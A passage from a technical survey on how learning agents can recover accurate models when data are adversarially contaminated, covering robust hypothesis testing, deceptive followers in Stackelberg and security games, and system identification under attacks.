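The attacker wins if these mixtures are identical. Wherever Q assigns more probability than P, the forged readings under P have to make up the difference. Added up over all such readings, the difference between Q and P is TV, and the honest data make up only a share 1 − e of the total, so the gap to fill is (1 − e)·TV. The attacker has a total probability of e to fill it with. The gap under Q is the same size, so the attacker can make the mixtures identical exactly when (1 − e)·TV ≤ e, which means

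TV ≤ e / (1 − e)

More data does not help, because each reading has the same distribution whichever model is true. Chen and colleagues use the same threshold to show how accurately any method can estimate parameters from contaminated data.

For the two normal models, the limit is an e of about 28%. As e approaches this value, Huber's log limits shrink to 0, and the readings have less and less effect. The limit is different if the attacker can delete readings or choose which true readings to overwrite.

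| What the attacker does | No test works if TV is at most | Limit for the two normal models |
|---|---|---|
| Adds forged readings, which make up a share e of the data | e/(1 − e) | 28% forged |
| Deletes a share d of the true readings | d | 38% deleted |
| Overwrites a share e, choosing which readings to lose | 2e | 19% overwritten |

Overwriting is the most powerful manipulation because each change removes evidence for the true model and adds evidence for the false one. Huber's protection doesn't cover the attack that added 0.6 to every reading, because that attack changes the distribution of the readings by a total variation distance of about 0.24, as much as overwriting 24% of them would. Clipping at ±1.5 would leave the expected total at about +1.7, still in favour of Q.

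These limits depend on how much the models' predictions differ in the agent's situation. In the scalar system with Gaussian disturbances of standard deviation 0.5, the models a = 1.2 and a = 1.5 predict next states that differ by 0.3 times the present state. At a state of 4, their total variation distance is 0.77, and the attacker has to forge about 43% of the transitions to make them indistinguishable. At a state of 0.5, the distance is 0.12, and forging about 11% is enough. At a state of 0, the attacker doesn't have to forge any. An agent that stays close to its target therefore gets less protection from robust testing, and it also learns less from honest data.

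### Testing while the data arrive

An adaptive agent checks the evidence after each reading, so the attacker can respond to what has happened so far. Checking repeatedly also gives random fluctuations more chances to cross the agent's threshold. Saha and Ramdas modify Huber's test to handle both problems.

The agent starts with an evidence score of 1 against P. After each reading, it updates the score:

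new score = old score × r / (m + (C − c)·e)

Here r is the clipped likelihood ratio of the reading, C and c are its upper and lower limits, and m is the average of r when P is true and nobody interferes. An attacker who changes the distribution of a reading by a total variation distance of at most e can raise the average of r by at most (C − c)·e, because r lies between c and C. The divisor allows for this increase, so when P is true, the score does not rise on average under any attack within that limit.

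A score that starts at 1, stays positive and does not rise on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An agent that rejects P when the score reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting it wrongly, even if it checks after every reading. This guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses how to contaminate each reading after seeing all the earlier ones, as long as each choice stays within e. An ordinary likelihood ratio test has no such guarantee, because one extreme reading can move its score to almost any value.

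This protection makes the test slower. For the two normal models, an ordinary test needs about 6 honest readings from Q to reach a score of 20, judging by the average growth of the log score. The robust test needs about 7 if it allows for 1% contamination and about 16 if it allows for 10%. If the attacker uses the full 10% to slow the test down, the test needs about 46 readings. Saha and Ramdas prove that the growth rate approaches that of the ordinary test as e shrinks to 0, and that the test can work only if e is less than half the total variation distance between the two models. For these normal models, that limit is 19%.

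They tested the method on the same two normal distributions and replaced 1% of the readings with draws from a very wide distribution. Averaged over ten runs with P true, the robust scores did not grow, while the ordinary scores fluctuated widely. Because the contamination was random, the simulation shows resistance to outliers more than to an attacker. The proof is stronger evidence, but it covers adaptive attackers only when P is true. When Q is true, the growth result assumes that the readings are independent and that their contamination follows a fixed distribution. An adaptive attacker therefore cannot make the agent wrongly reject P more than 5% of the time, but might delay a correct rejection longer than the growth result suggests.

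### How many readings a robust test needs

Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, ask how much data an agent needs to choose between two models when an attacker interferes. They count the smallest number of readings for which the two worst-case error probabilities add up to at most 10%. Without an attacker, this number is roughly 1/H, where H is the squared Hellinger distance:

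H = Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))²

This distance gives a lot of weight to readings that are rare under one model and impossible under the other. If e is less than H/9, an attacker can increase the number of readings needed by at most a constant factor. For the two normal models, this condition allows contamination of up to about 2.6%.

Above that level, the number of readings needed can rise sharply. Vallinayagam and colleagues show this with models that have three possible outcomes. In one example, P gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.508 and 0.002, and Q gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The third outcome is impossible under Q, so without an attacker, seeing it once proves P, and the agent needs about 500 readings to see it, ignoring constant factors. An attacker who can overwrite 0.1% of the readings can make the third outcome equally common under both models. The agent then has to rely on the small differences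 in the probabilities of the first two outcomes, and needs about 16,000 readings.

The change can be very abrupt when the third outcome is rarer. If that outcome occurs twice in a million readings under P, and the attacker can overwrite one reading in a million, the agent needs about 16 billion readings. If the attacker can overwrite 3% fewer readings, it cannot fully hide the difference in the third outcome, and the agent needs only about 1 billion.

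An agent that overestimates e may therefore collect far more data than it needs, but underestimating e can be worse. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that a clipped test calibrated for slightly too little contamination can fail completely. In the three-outcome example, such a test still counts the third outcome as weak evidence for P. When Q is true, the attacker can produce that outcome often enough to outweigh the uncorrupted evidence, so the probability of a wrong choice approaches 1 as the agent collects more readings. The Scheffé test avoids this miscalibration because it has no setting that depends on e.

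Vallinayagam and colleagues also compare two kinds of attacker. An oblivious attacker fixes the contaminated distribution before the readings are drawn at random from it. An adaptive attacker sees the whole data set before deciding what to change. Up to constant factors, the number of readings needed against an adaptive attacker with budget e lies between the numbers needed against oblivious attackers with budgets slightly below and slightly above e. Seeing the data therefore helps the attacker no more than a small increase in budget would, such as from 1% to 1.01%. Unlike the layered defence for bandits, a clipped test does not need to hide a random choice from the attacker.

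Adaptive attackers may still do harm. Since a small increase in budget can sometimes multiply the number of readings needed, an attacker who sees the data could in principle have the same effect. An agent can allow for this by calibrating its test for a slightly larger attack budget than it expects.

### Deletion and rare events

Clipping limits how much a reading can add to the total, but an attacker can also raise the total by deleting low readings. In the earlier example, deleting the three lowest of the nineteen readings raises the ordinary total by 5.8 and the total clipped at ±1.5 by only 4.5. But clipping those three readings had already raised the total by 1.3, so both totals end at −3.7. In both cases, the attacker needs seven deletions to make the agent favour Q.

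Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that a clipped test is also optimal against deletion if its limits are calibrated for deletion instead of forgery. With many readings from the two normal models, both the ordinary test and the test clipped at ±1.5 fail once the attacker deletes the lowest 30%. Tighter limits help somewhat. As the log limits approach 0, the test becomes a count of readings above and below 0.5, which can withstand deletions of up to 38%. If the attacker deletes more than that, the remaining readings could have come from either model, so no calibration can help.

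Robust testing offers the least protection when two models differ only in rare events. Suppose a valve jams once in a million steps under P and once in a thousand under Q, and the models otherwise agree. If Q is true, a thousand steps typically include one jam, which adds 6.9 to the log odds for Q. The 999 ordinary steps together contribute −1, so the total is 5.9 and the agent favours Q by about 370 to 1. Clipping at 1.5 cannot distinguish a real jam from a forged one, so it reduces the contribution of either to 1.5. The total is then only 0.5, which leaves the agent almost undecided.

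An attacker can remove even this weak evidence by deleting a single record. The total variation distance between the two models is about 0.001, so an attacker who can forge or delete about one record in a thousand can prevent any test from distinguishing them. The agent can raise that fraction only by making the models' predictions differ more often, for example by testing the valve under conditions where Q predicts frequent jams.

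## What if the thing being modelled is the attacker?

An agent sometimes has to model another player, as when a ranger tries to predict where a poacher will strike. The player can mislead the agent by acting as if it had different aims, without tampering with any sensor or record. Every observation is then accurate, but the agent learns a false model of the player.

### The leader-follower game

Game theorists model this situation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader commits to a strategy, which can be random, such as patrolling one area on 75% of days. The follower knows the strategy, but not where the patrol will be on a given day, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff for itself. A leader who knows the follower's payoffs can predict the response to every strategy and pick the one that is best for the leader. If two actions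 are equally good for the follower, game theorists usually assume it takes the one the leader prefers, because the leader can make that action slightly better for the follower with a tiny change of strategy.

A follower's type is their full set of payoffs. A leader who does not know the follower's type can try several strategies, watch the responses and select the type that explains them. Each type therefore serves as an environment model, and a follower who imitates another type's responses is an attacker.

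### The poacher's false preferences

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a ranger can patrol one of two areas and a poacher can raid one of them. Type A and type B poachers are equally common and differ only in what they gain from a successful raid.

| Ranger's area | Poacher's area | Ranger's payoff | Type A's payoff | Type B's payoff |
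|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

If the ranger patrols area 1 with probability p, a type-A poacher expects 3 − 4p from raiding area 1 and 4p/3 − 1 from raiding area 2. The poacher raids area 1 if p is at most 3/4, and the ranger then expects 2p − 1. The ranger's best choice is therefore p = 3/4, which gives the ranger 1/2 and the poacher 0. Against type B, the same reasoning gives p = 1/2, and both sides expect 0.

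The ranger can tell honest poachers apart by patrolling area 1 with probability 0.6, because type A then raids area 1 and type B raids area 2. But a type-A poacher can raid area 2 during this test. Its expected payoff from that raid is −0.2 instead of 0.6, but the ranger concludes that it is type B and switches to p = 1/2. The poacher can now raid area 1 for an expected payoff of 1, where an honest type-A poacher would get 0. One such raid gains it more than the 0.8 it gave up in the test, while the ranger's expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 0. Updating the odds of each type by Bayes' rule would not help, because both types now behave identically.

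Trusting the follower can be worse than not learning at all. In another of Gan and colleagues' examples, a leader who believes the follower can get a payoff arbitrarily close to 0, while a leader who always plays the same action averages 0.5. But some lies help both sides. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the follower pretends to value mutual cooperation, which persuades the leader to cooperate, and both do better than if both had defected.

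In randomly generated games, leaders who trusted deceitful followers usually did almost as well as leaders with honest followers. Gan and colleagues suggest that the lies that helped leaders offset the lies that hurt them. The losses grew with the number of possible types, because a follower with more types to choose from can find a better one to imitate.

### Learning a strategy the defender already had

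Lies are more consistently harmful when the players' interests conflict. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies security games, in which a defender spreads a limited number of guards over several targets and an attacker picks one to strike.

Suppose one guard protects two sites. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 3 at site A or 1 at site B. If it fails, neither gains or loses anything. Against an honest attacker, the best defence protects A 75% of the time and B 25%. The attacker then expects 0.75 from either site and strikes A, and the defender loses 0.25 on average. If the attacker instead behaves as if A were worth only 1, the defender learns to protect each site half the time. The attacker still strikes A, but now expects 1.5, and the defender's expected loss doubles to 0.5.

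Equal protection is the defender's maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result. The defender could have worked it out from its own payoffs, so it learned nothing useful. Gan and colleagues prove that in these security games, an attacker who can imitate any type always has an optimal lie that leads the defender to a maximin strategy. If that strategy protects each target some but not all of the time, every optimal lie leads to it. One such lie is for the attacker to pretend that it gains exactly what the defender loses.

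This is because a defender who optimises against any type, real or false, expects at least its maximin payoff. The target that the attacker strikes must therefore have at least as much protection as the maximin strategy gives it. The attacker wants that target to have as little protection as possible, so it can do no better than bring the defender down to the maximin level. In the example, no lie can reduce protection at the site the attacker strikes below 50%.

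### Choosing any false payoffs

A poacher limited to two types can compare them. But in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) let the follower invent any payoffs, so it has infinitely many lies to choose from. They prove that the follower can steer the leader to an outcome (a leader strategy and a follower response) exactly when the leader believes that outcome gives it at least its maximin payoff.

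The follower can therefore find its best lie by solving one linear program for each of its possible responses, which standard software does quickly. Each program finds the leader strategy that maximises the follower's true payoff while leaving the leader with at least the maximin payoff. The follower picks the strategy with the highest payoff for itself, then constructs false payoffs that make that strategy the leader's optimal choice.

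With those payoffs, the follower responds to strategies the leader might prefer in ways that hurt the leader, so every better option looks unattainable. If the follower chose these responses arbitrarily, they might not fit any possible payoffs, which would expose the lie. Birmpas and colleagues show how to find payoffs that produce suitable responses, and their method runs in time polynomial in the size of the game. With an arbitrarily small sacrifice, the follower can also ensure that the leader has only one optimal choice.

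In the ranger's game, the maximin payoff is about −0.0025. The best possible lie would therefore give a type-A poacher about 1.005, barely more than the 1 it gets by imitating type B. In other games the gain can be very large. In one of Birmpas and colleagues' examples, the leader in effect demands a share of a sum of 1, and the follower can refuse and take a safe alternative instead. If the alternative is worth 0.1, the leader demands 0.9. If the follower behaves as if the alternative were worth 0.99, the leader demands only 0.01, and the follower keeps 0.99 instead of 0.1.

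### Committing to a response policy

All these lies work because the leader plays the best strategy against the type it has learned. The leader can instead announce a policy in advance that sets its response to each type it might learn, and choose those responses to make imitation unattractive.

In the ranger's game, the best policy keeps p = 3/4 for type A. For type B, the ranger patrols area 1 just over half the time, so that a real type-B poacher prefers area 2. This lowers the ranger's payoff against type B from 0 to about −0.005. But a type-A poacher who imitates type B must then raid area 2, for an expected payoff of about −1/3, so it does better by being honest and getting 0. The ranger averages 0.2475 over the two types, compared with 0 both for trusting the poacher and for the best single patrol that ignores types.

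The defender with two sites can do something similar. After learning that the sites are equally valuable to the attacker, it can protect A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker who keeps pretending the sites are equal must then strike B, and expects 0.51 instead of the 0.75 it would get by being honest. But the defender should not reduce B's protection after every result. If it protected the sites 75% and 24% of the time against an honest attacker, that attacker would switch to B and succeed 76% of the time. The policy also has to discourage subtler lies. An attacker who pretends that A is worth 2, for example, leads a trusting defender to protect A two-thirds of the time, and expects 1 from striking it.

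Gan and colleagues prove that for Stackelberg games with many types, even finding a reasonably good approximation to the best policy is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may randomise between responses and requires a policy under which every type does best by being honest. For security games with a finite list of types, Gan, Guo and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose policy also makes honesty the best choice for every type.

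They judge a policy by the ratio of the defender's payoff to what it would have got from an honest attacker, taking the worst case over all attacker types. When they generated the types at random, ignoring manipulation did little harm. When they always included the type whose gains equal the defender's losses, trusting the attacker did much worse, and the best policy sometimes achieved nearly the same payoff as against an honest attacker. The benefit of accounting for manipulation therefore depends heavily on whether the defender considers that type possible, which seems likely when the attacker is an enemy.

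A defender with no list of types can instead play the strategy that is best against the learned type, while steering the attacker at random towards one of the targets that this type values equally. An honest attacker loses nothing, but an imitator may have to strike a target it does not want. In the two-site example, this reduces the value of the lie from 1.5 to 1, which is still more than the attacker gets by being honest. Gan and colleagues found that in simulations this method usually did better than the trusting defender but worse than the best policy.

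### What imitation costs

The attacker has to keep acting like the type it imitates, even when that goes against its interests. How much this protects the agent depends on how often the attacker's true type would act differently from the imitated one.

In pricing, a buyer can sometimes imitate one with a lower valuation without losing anything. Suppose a seller repeatedly offers an item to the same buyer, who values it at 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability. The best fixed price is 96, which earns 32 per round on average. If the seller tries to earn more by starting at 96 and dropping to 35 after a refusal, a buyer who values the item at 96 loses nothing by refusing and waiting for the lower price, because it gains nothing by paying 96. No pricing rule that responds to past purchases can beat the best fixed price if the buyer is strategic and as patient as the seller, a result known as the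 No Learning Theorem.

*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows that this result depends on special features of pricing. Suppose the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61 in each of two rounds. It charges 61 first, and after a refusal it randomises between 22 and 61 so that the average price is 35. A buyer with a value of 96 gains 35 in each round by accepting 61, or 70 in total. If it refuses the first offer, it gains nothing in the first round and an average of 61 in the second, so honesty is better. The seller earns about 26.2 per round, compared with 23.3 from its best fixed strategy.

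With three rounds, the same rule would fail, because refusing once would secure two cheaper rounds and raise the total gain from 105 to 122. The general construction by Albert and colleagues therefore has the leader wait until the last round to use what it has learned. A follower who imitates another type then loses something in every earlier round and benefits only in the last. Albert and colleagues prove that in randomly generated games, the probability that a leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of types grows. However, the proof guarantees an improvement only in the final round, so the average gain per round may be very small.

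A follower can also imitate another type only partly. In Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, the follower's type is a number, which the leader estimates from noisy observations of the follower's actions. Each deviation from the follower's best immediate response reduces its payoff in proportion to the square of the deviation. With one choice of payoffs, a follower of type 1 would like the leader to believe that its type is 3. But if the leader averages its observations, the best constant deviation moves the estimate only to 1.4, because deviating further would lose the follower more than it gained.

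The cost limits how far the estimate moves, but not how long the manipulation lasts. Güçlü and colleagues prove that if the follower's deviations cost it at most C over T rounds, the leader's worst-case regret grows in proportion to the larger of log T and C, up to a maximum proportional to T. Ignoring constants, worst-case regret over a million rounds is about 14 without manipulation and 1,000 when C is 1,000. A follower who deviates by a fixed amount in every round therefore causes regret proportional to T. Averaging the observations achieves the general bound even if the leader does not know C, and no other estimation method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

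An attacker who can act through decoys loses less reward by deceiving. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, simulated a network operator who hides one important machine among four decoys, while an intruder tries to infer from the machines' behaviour which one matters. Here the operator is the deceiver. Without deception, an intruder using a neural network identified the real machine in all 100 runs. It never did so at two moderate levels of deception, but at one stronger level it succeeded in 42 runs. The operator kept at least 98% of the best possible reward, but each decoy carried only 1% of the real machine's reward, so changing the decoys' behaviour reduced the total reward very little.

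When deception takes extra effort and the observer expects it, the attacker may do best to deceive only some of the time. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who travels towards a secret destination while a defender tries to infer it. In equilibrium, the attacker chooses at random between the shortest paths and longer, more misleading ones.

### Building a reputation, then switching

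The policies above assume the attacker keeps imitating the same type. An attacker who stops after the agent has adapted can avoid most of the loss from imitating, although the agent may then notice the deception. If a type-A poacher raided area 1 after the ranger had adopted the special patrol for type B, the poacher would expect a payoff of about 1 again, but a real type-B poacher would never raid area 1 under that patrol. Gan and colleagues leave such switching to later work.

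Some agents never notice a switch because they only count past actions. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that choose whichever action would have earned the most against the attacker's past behaviour. In one game, the attacker picks one of two actions and the learner tries to match it. A correct guess wins 1 from the attacker and a wrong guess loses 1, but the learner can sit out for a tiny reward. If the attacker alternates between its actions, the learner guesses wrong when one action is ahead in the count and sits out when the counts are level. The attacker wins about 500 over a thousand rounds, whereas the best strategy it could announce in advance would earn 0.

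Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal sequence of deceptive actions against this learner is NP-hard. This hardness gives the learner little protection, because simple alternation already works well in this game. In some other games, deception gains the attacker nothing, for example when one of the learner's actions is best whatever the attacker does. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a similar attack on a bandit learner, in which the attacker first makes one option give high rewards and then changes its own behaviour so that the option is no longer the learner's best choice.

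The learner can limit these gains by keeping its swap regret low as well as its ordinary regret. Swap regret measures how much better the learner would have done if it had replaced one action with another every time it chose the first. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), when the players' payoffs are known, an attacker can sometimes exploit a learner whose average ordinary regret shrinks to zero. But if the learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the attacker's long-run average payoff cannot exceed what it could get by openly committing to its best strategy.

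## When can the true dynamics be recovered from attacked data?

An attacker who can push a system at every step can hide its true dynamics for ever, even from an agent that reads every state correctly. Kim and Lavaei (2024), in *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances*, show this with a scalar system that has no input, x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t). The attacker always pushes by 1 against the sign of the state. With a = 0.5 and a starting state of 0.5, the first four steps are

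0.5 → −0.75 → 0.625 → −0.6875 → 0.65625

The state changes sign at every step, as it would if a were negative, so any method that picks the value of a whose predictions best fit the observed states returns a negative number, however long the record. Least squares gives about −1.03 after these four steps and tends to −1 as the record grows. Under the false model a = −1, disturbances of only −0.25, −0.125, −0.0625 and −0.03125 explain the steps, while the true model requires a disturbance of size 1 each time. An eliminating agent with a disturbance limit of 1 never discards the true value, but its consistent set runs from about −2.17 to 0.5, with the true value at the upper end.

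The agent has a better chance of recovering the true dynamics if the attacker is absent at some random moments. On a step without a push, the state halves exactly, for example from 0.625 to 0.3125. Every such clean step gives a value of 0.5 for a, whereas the four attacked steps above give −1.5, −0.83, −1.1 and −0.95. The agent can't tell which steps are clean, so it needs an estimator that finds the value the clean steps share.

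### Estimators that ignore the size of an error

Suppose five records all start from a state of 4. In the three records that weren't attacked, the next state is 2. In the other two, the attacker added 10, so the next state is 12. Least squares in effect averages the five next states to get 6, then divides by 4 to get an estimate of 1.5. If the attacker adds 1,000 instead of 10, the estimate rises to 100.5.

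Minimising the sum of the absolute residuals gives exactly 0.5 in both cases. Raising the estimate from 0.5 to 0.51 makes each of the three clean residuals 0.04 larger and each of the two attacked residuals 0.04 smaller, so the total rises by 0.04 whether the attacker added 10 or 1,000.

With several states, each residual is a vector. To avoid squaring it, the agent can add up either the lengths of the residuals (the unsquared norm) or the absolute values of all their coordinates. The table shows how strongly one residual affects the estimate in each coordinate, up to a constant factor.

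| Estimator | Pull of the residual (3, 4) | Pull of the residual (3, 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (3, 4) | (3, 400) |
| Unsquared norm | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.0075, 1) |
| Absolute error | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The unsquared norm limits a residual's total influence on the estimate, but a large error in one coordinate still changes the influence of the others. With absolute error, each coordinate's influence depends only on the sign of its own error. The two estimators are identical in a scalar system.

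When the steps come from one run of a system, they start from different states, and a step from a larger state has more weight in the estimate. Feng and Lavaei (2021) prove in *Learning of Dynamical Systems under Adversarial Attacks* that the scalar estimator recovers *a* exactly whenever the absolute values of the states at the clean steps add up to more than those at the attacked steps.

The opposing-sign attack fails this way once the attacker misses enough steps. Suppose it attacks only steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 of the first ten. The starting states of the attacked steps then sum to about 1.87, and those of the clean steps to about 3.21. The absolute-error estimate is exactly 0.5, while least squares gives −0.09.

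### Exact recovery below one half

Kim and Lavaei extend this to systems with d states, x(t+1) = A·x(t) + w(t), where the agent has to find the whole matrix A. They make four assumptions:

- The matrix A shrinks every state, so without disturbances the system settles to 0.
- At each step the attacker acts with probability p, whatever has happened before, and otherwise there is no disturbance at all.
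- Extreme attacks are about as rare as extreme values of a normal distribution. Attacks with a fixed maximum size always meet this condition.
- Given the past, each attack varies randomly by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

If p is below one half, the absolute-error estimator returns exactly the true matrix after a finite time, with probability as close to 1 as the user likes. This holds even if the attacks are very large, always push in the same direction, and depend on everything that has happened so far.

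The last assumption keeps the data varied enough to identify the dynamics. Without it, the attacker could push the state to 0 at the first opportunity and leave it there, and the later clean steps would contain no information about the dynamics. The assumption also restricts the attacker more than the paper's phrase "arbitrary disturbances" suggests. The opposing-sign attack doesn't satisfy it, because the state completely determines the disturbance.

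The proof relies on clean steps having more total influence on the estimate than attacked ones. The attacker's chance of acting, p, doesn't depend on the state, so clean and attacked steps start from states of the same size on average, and the more numerous group has more influence. Kim and Lavaei first treat attacks that are equally likely to be positive or negative in each coordinate. The effects of these attacks cancel over time, so the clean steps determine the estimate, and the method works for any p below 1. If the attacker always pushes the same way, the proof pairs each attack with a clean step and treats that clean step as an attack of opposite sign and negligible size. The pairs make up a share 2p of all steps and their signs balance, so the remaining share of 1 − 2p determines the estimate. This requires p to be below one half, which is also the contamination limit from robust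 testing for two models whose predictions never overlap.

The theorem's bound on recovery time is proportional to d/(p·(1 − 2p)²), apart from logarithmic factors. It is about 9 times longer at p = 0.47 than at p = 0.4, and about 80 times longer at p = 0.49. The bound is shortest at p = 1/6 because, in a system without inputs, the attacks are also the only source of excitation. It also scales with the tenth power of the ratio of the attacks' overall size to their random variation, so making the attacks ten times larger without varying them more raises the bound by a factor of ten billion.

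Simulations suggest that this part of the bound is very loose. In one test, each coordinate of an attack had a mean of 100 or 300, depending on the sign of the state, and a variance of only 5. The absolute-error estimator still recovered the matrix for p up to 0.47. When p was close to one half, the estimator's error alternated between zero and positive values, and at exactly one half it levelled off above zero. In another test, where attacks had balanced signs but a nonzero mean, the estimator succeeded at every attack rate tried.

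Least squares and the unsquared norm levelled off at a positive error in both tests. This is surprising for the unsquared norm when p is below one half. A clean step and an attacked step from the same state can influence that estimator equally too, so the clean majority should again favour the true dynamics. The runs may have been too short to show this.

Exact recovery also requires clean steps to have no disturbance at all. Kim and Lavaei point out that ordinary Gaussian noise alone keeps any estimator's error from falling faster than 1/√T. *Huber-based Robust System Identification with Near-Optimal Guarantees Across Independent and Adversarial Regimes* (2026) uses a loss that squares small residuals and takes the absolute value of large ones. Under sparse attacks with a nonzero mean, the estimator's error is at most proportional to μ, the threshold between small and large residuals. *System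 Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes* (2026) also addresses robustness to both noise and attacks.

### When the agent sees only part of the state

Most agents can't measure every state. They apply inputs u(t) and receive outputs y(t) = C·x(t) + D·u(t), where C may hide most of the state. They then try to learn how each of their last k inputs affects the present output. These effects are the Markov parameters, and an agent with enough of them can build an equivalent model of the system.

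The effects of an attack last longer when states are hidden. An agent that sees every state can compare each one with the one before, so an attack spoils only one comparison. If the agent sees only outputs, an attack disturbs every later output, though the disturbance shrinks by some factor ρ at each step. An output is nearly clean only if the last s steps were all free of attacks, which happens with probability (1 − p)^s if each step is attacked with probability p. Most outputs must be nearly clean, and Kim and Lavaei guarantee this by requiring p to be below 1/(2s).

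*System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) requires the attack probability p to be below 1/(4k − 2) to recover a model of order k. This limit is 5.6% for k = 5 and 2.6% for k = 10, so attacks must be rare. If the past affects the system for at most 2k − 1 steps, the absolute-error estimator recovers the Markov parameters exactly. Otherwise, an error remains that shrinks exponentially as k grows. In simulations with 300 states and 9 outputs, least squares had an error of at least 1,000. The absolute-error estimator had zero error for systems with this finite memory, and for the others its error was closer to zero with k = 10 than with k = 5.

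Kim and Lavaei (2025), in *Bridging Batch and Streaming Estimations to System Identification under Adversarial Attacks*, switch to the unsquared norm, which removes a factor that grew with the number of outputs. For any p below one half, the error is of order ρ^s, where s is the largest whole number, up to k − 1, with p < 1/(2s). The table illustrates this for ρ = 0.5 and a large enough k.

| Attack probability | Steps s | Error, ignoring constants |
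|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.06 |
| 4% | 12 | 0.0002 |

More data doesn't lower these errors. Most outputs contain traces of attacks older than s steps, and the agent knows nothing about their average, so it can't subtract them or wait for them to cancel.

This batch estimator also gives no guarantee before it has enough data. For that period, Kim and Lavaei propose a streaming method that updates the estimate once every k steps, using one output each time. If p is below 1/(2(k − 1)), the streaming method's expected error falls as k/√t until it reaches a floor. Without prior knowledge of the system, the proved floor is roughly the square root of the batch error. For ρ = 0.5 and k = 11, the floor is about 0.03, compared with a batch error of about 0.001, ignoring smaller factors.

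Some error can be unavoidable. Kim, Fang and Lavaei (2026), in *On the Sharp Input-Output Analysis of Nonlinear Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, model the output of a nonlinear system as a weighted sum of chosen functions of its recent inputs. If the agent uses the last τ inputs and p is below 1/(2τ), the error is of order ρ^τ, and they construct a system on which no estimator can do better. In that system, occasional large attacks always keep the state above 1, so the agent cannot distinguish two models that differ only near 0. This requires attacks that grow with the length of the record, so the result leaves open whether an attacker with a fixed limit on attack size could do the same.

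They also simulated a power grid in which the agent sees only some of the generators. The attacker occasionally injected a large amount of power with the same sign as the control input. Least squares did badly, as expected when disturbances don't average to zero. Minimizing the unsquared norm did better.

### Confining attacks to known channels

Requiring attacks to become rarer as the agent wants more accuracy is a serious restriction. *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (Kim and Lavaei, 2026) replaces it with a restriction on where attacks can enter. The designer protects parts of the system so that every attack enters through a known set of channels, described by a matrix E. The disturbance is E·w(t), where the attacker still chooses w(t). The designer must also know C, the matrix that turns states into outputs.

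A small example shows why this helps. Suppose that the attacker can push only the first of two states, and that both states next take half the first state's present value:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5·x₁(t) + w(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5·x₁(t)

Starting from 0, a single push of 8 produces the readings (8, 0), (4, 4), (2, 2) and (1, 1). The differences within each pair are 8, 0, 0 and 0. Each difference equals the newest attack and is unaffected by older ones, so the agent can judge each step separately instead of waiting for a run of clean steps.

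Such a combination of outputs exists under two conditions. The outputs must show each direction of a new attack separately, and no mixture of the effects of the previous s − 1 attacks may look like the effect of a new one. The right combination depends on the unknown dynamics, so the agent doesn't know it in advance. The agent finds one by minimising the unsquared norm of the part of the combined outputs that the agent's inputs don't explain, while requiring that a new attack appear at full strength.

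The resulting error bound holds for any fixed p below one half and is proportional to

(ρ/(1 − p))^s / (1 − 2p)

leaving out factors that don't involve s or p, apart from one that is at most 1. The bound shrinks as s grows only if ρ is smaller than 1 − p. The condition for accurate estimates is therefore

p < min(0.5, 1 − ρ)

If disturbances shrink by half at each step (ρ = 0.5), the system meets this condition for every p below one half. With ρ = 0.9, it meets the condition only if the attacker acts on fewer than 10% of steps. So for a system where disturbances fade slowly, a guarantee for any p below one half means only that a bound exists, and that bound may be useless.

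Greater accuracy also takes much more data. With ρ = 0.5 and p = 0.3, raising s by one cuts the error bound by about 29% but multiplies the largest term in the required record length by about 4. Halving the bound therefore takes roughly 17 times as much data.

The method doesn't return the Markov parameters directly, so the agent uses its residuals to identify which steps the attacker touched. It keeps only outputs that end a long enough run of small residuals, and fits those by ordinary least squares. Kim and Lavaei tested this on a simulated network with 100 states, one attack channel and p = 0.1. Runs of nine small residuals and a threshold of one millionth gave small errors for both of the agents they report. Runs of seven, or higher thresholds, gave inaccurate estimates. When p is 0.1, about 39% of steps end a run of nine attack-free steps, but only 4% do when p is 0.3. A threshold this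 strict also works only because the simulation has no ordinary noise. In a real plant, noise would push nearly every residual above it.

### Tracking a state through false readings

A related problem arises when the agent knows the dynamics but the attacker falsifies the sensor readings. The Kalman filter, the standard tool for estimating the state, predicts the next state from the model, then corrects the prediction in proportion to the gap between the predicted and actual readings. Nothing limits this correction, so one false reading can move the estimate any distance.

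In *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021) assume that an attacker controls each reading with some probability η below one half. The attacker can see everything and choose all the false values together. No filter can recover the exact path of the state, because even uncorrupted readings are noisy and there is only one per step. Chen and colleagues therefore compare their filter with an ideal one that is given the positions of the false readings and leaves them out.

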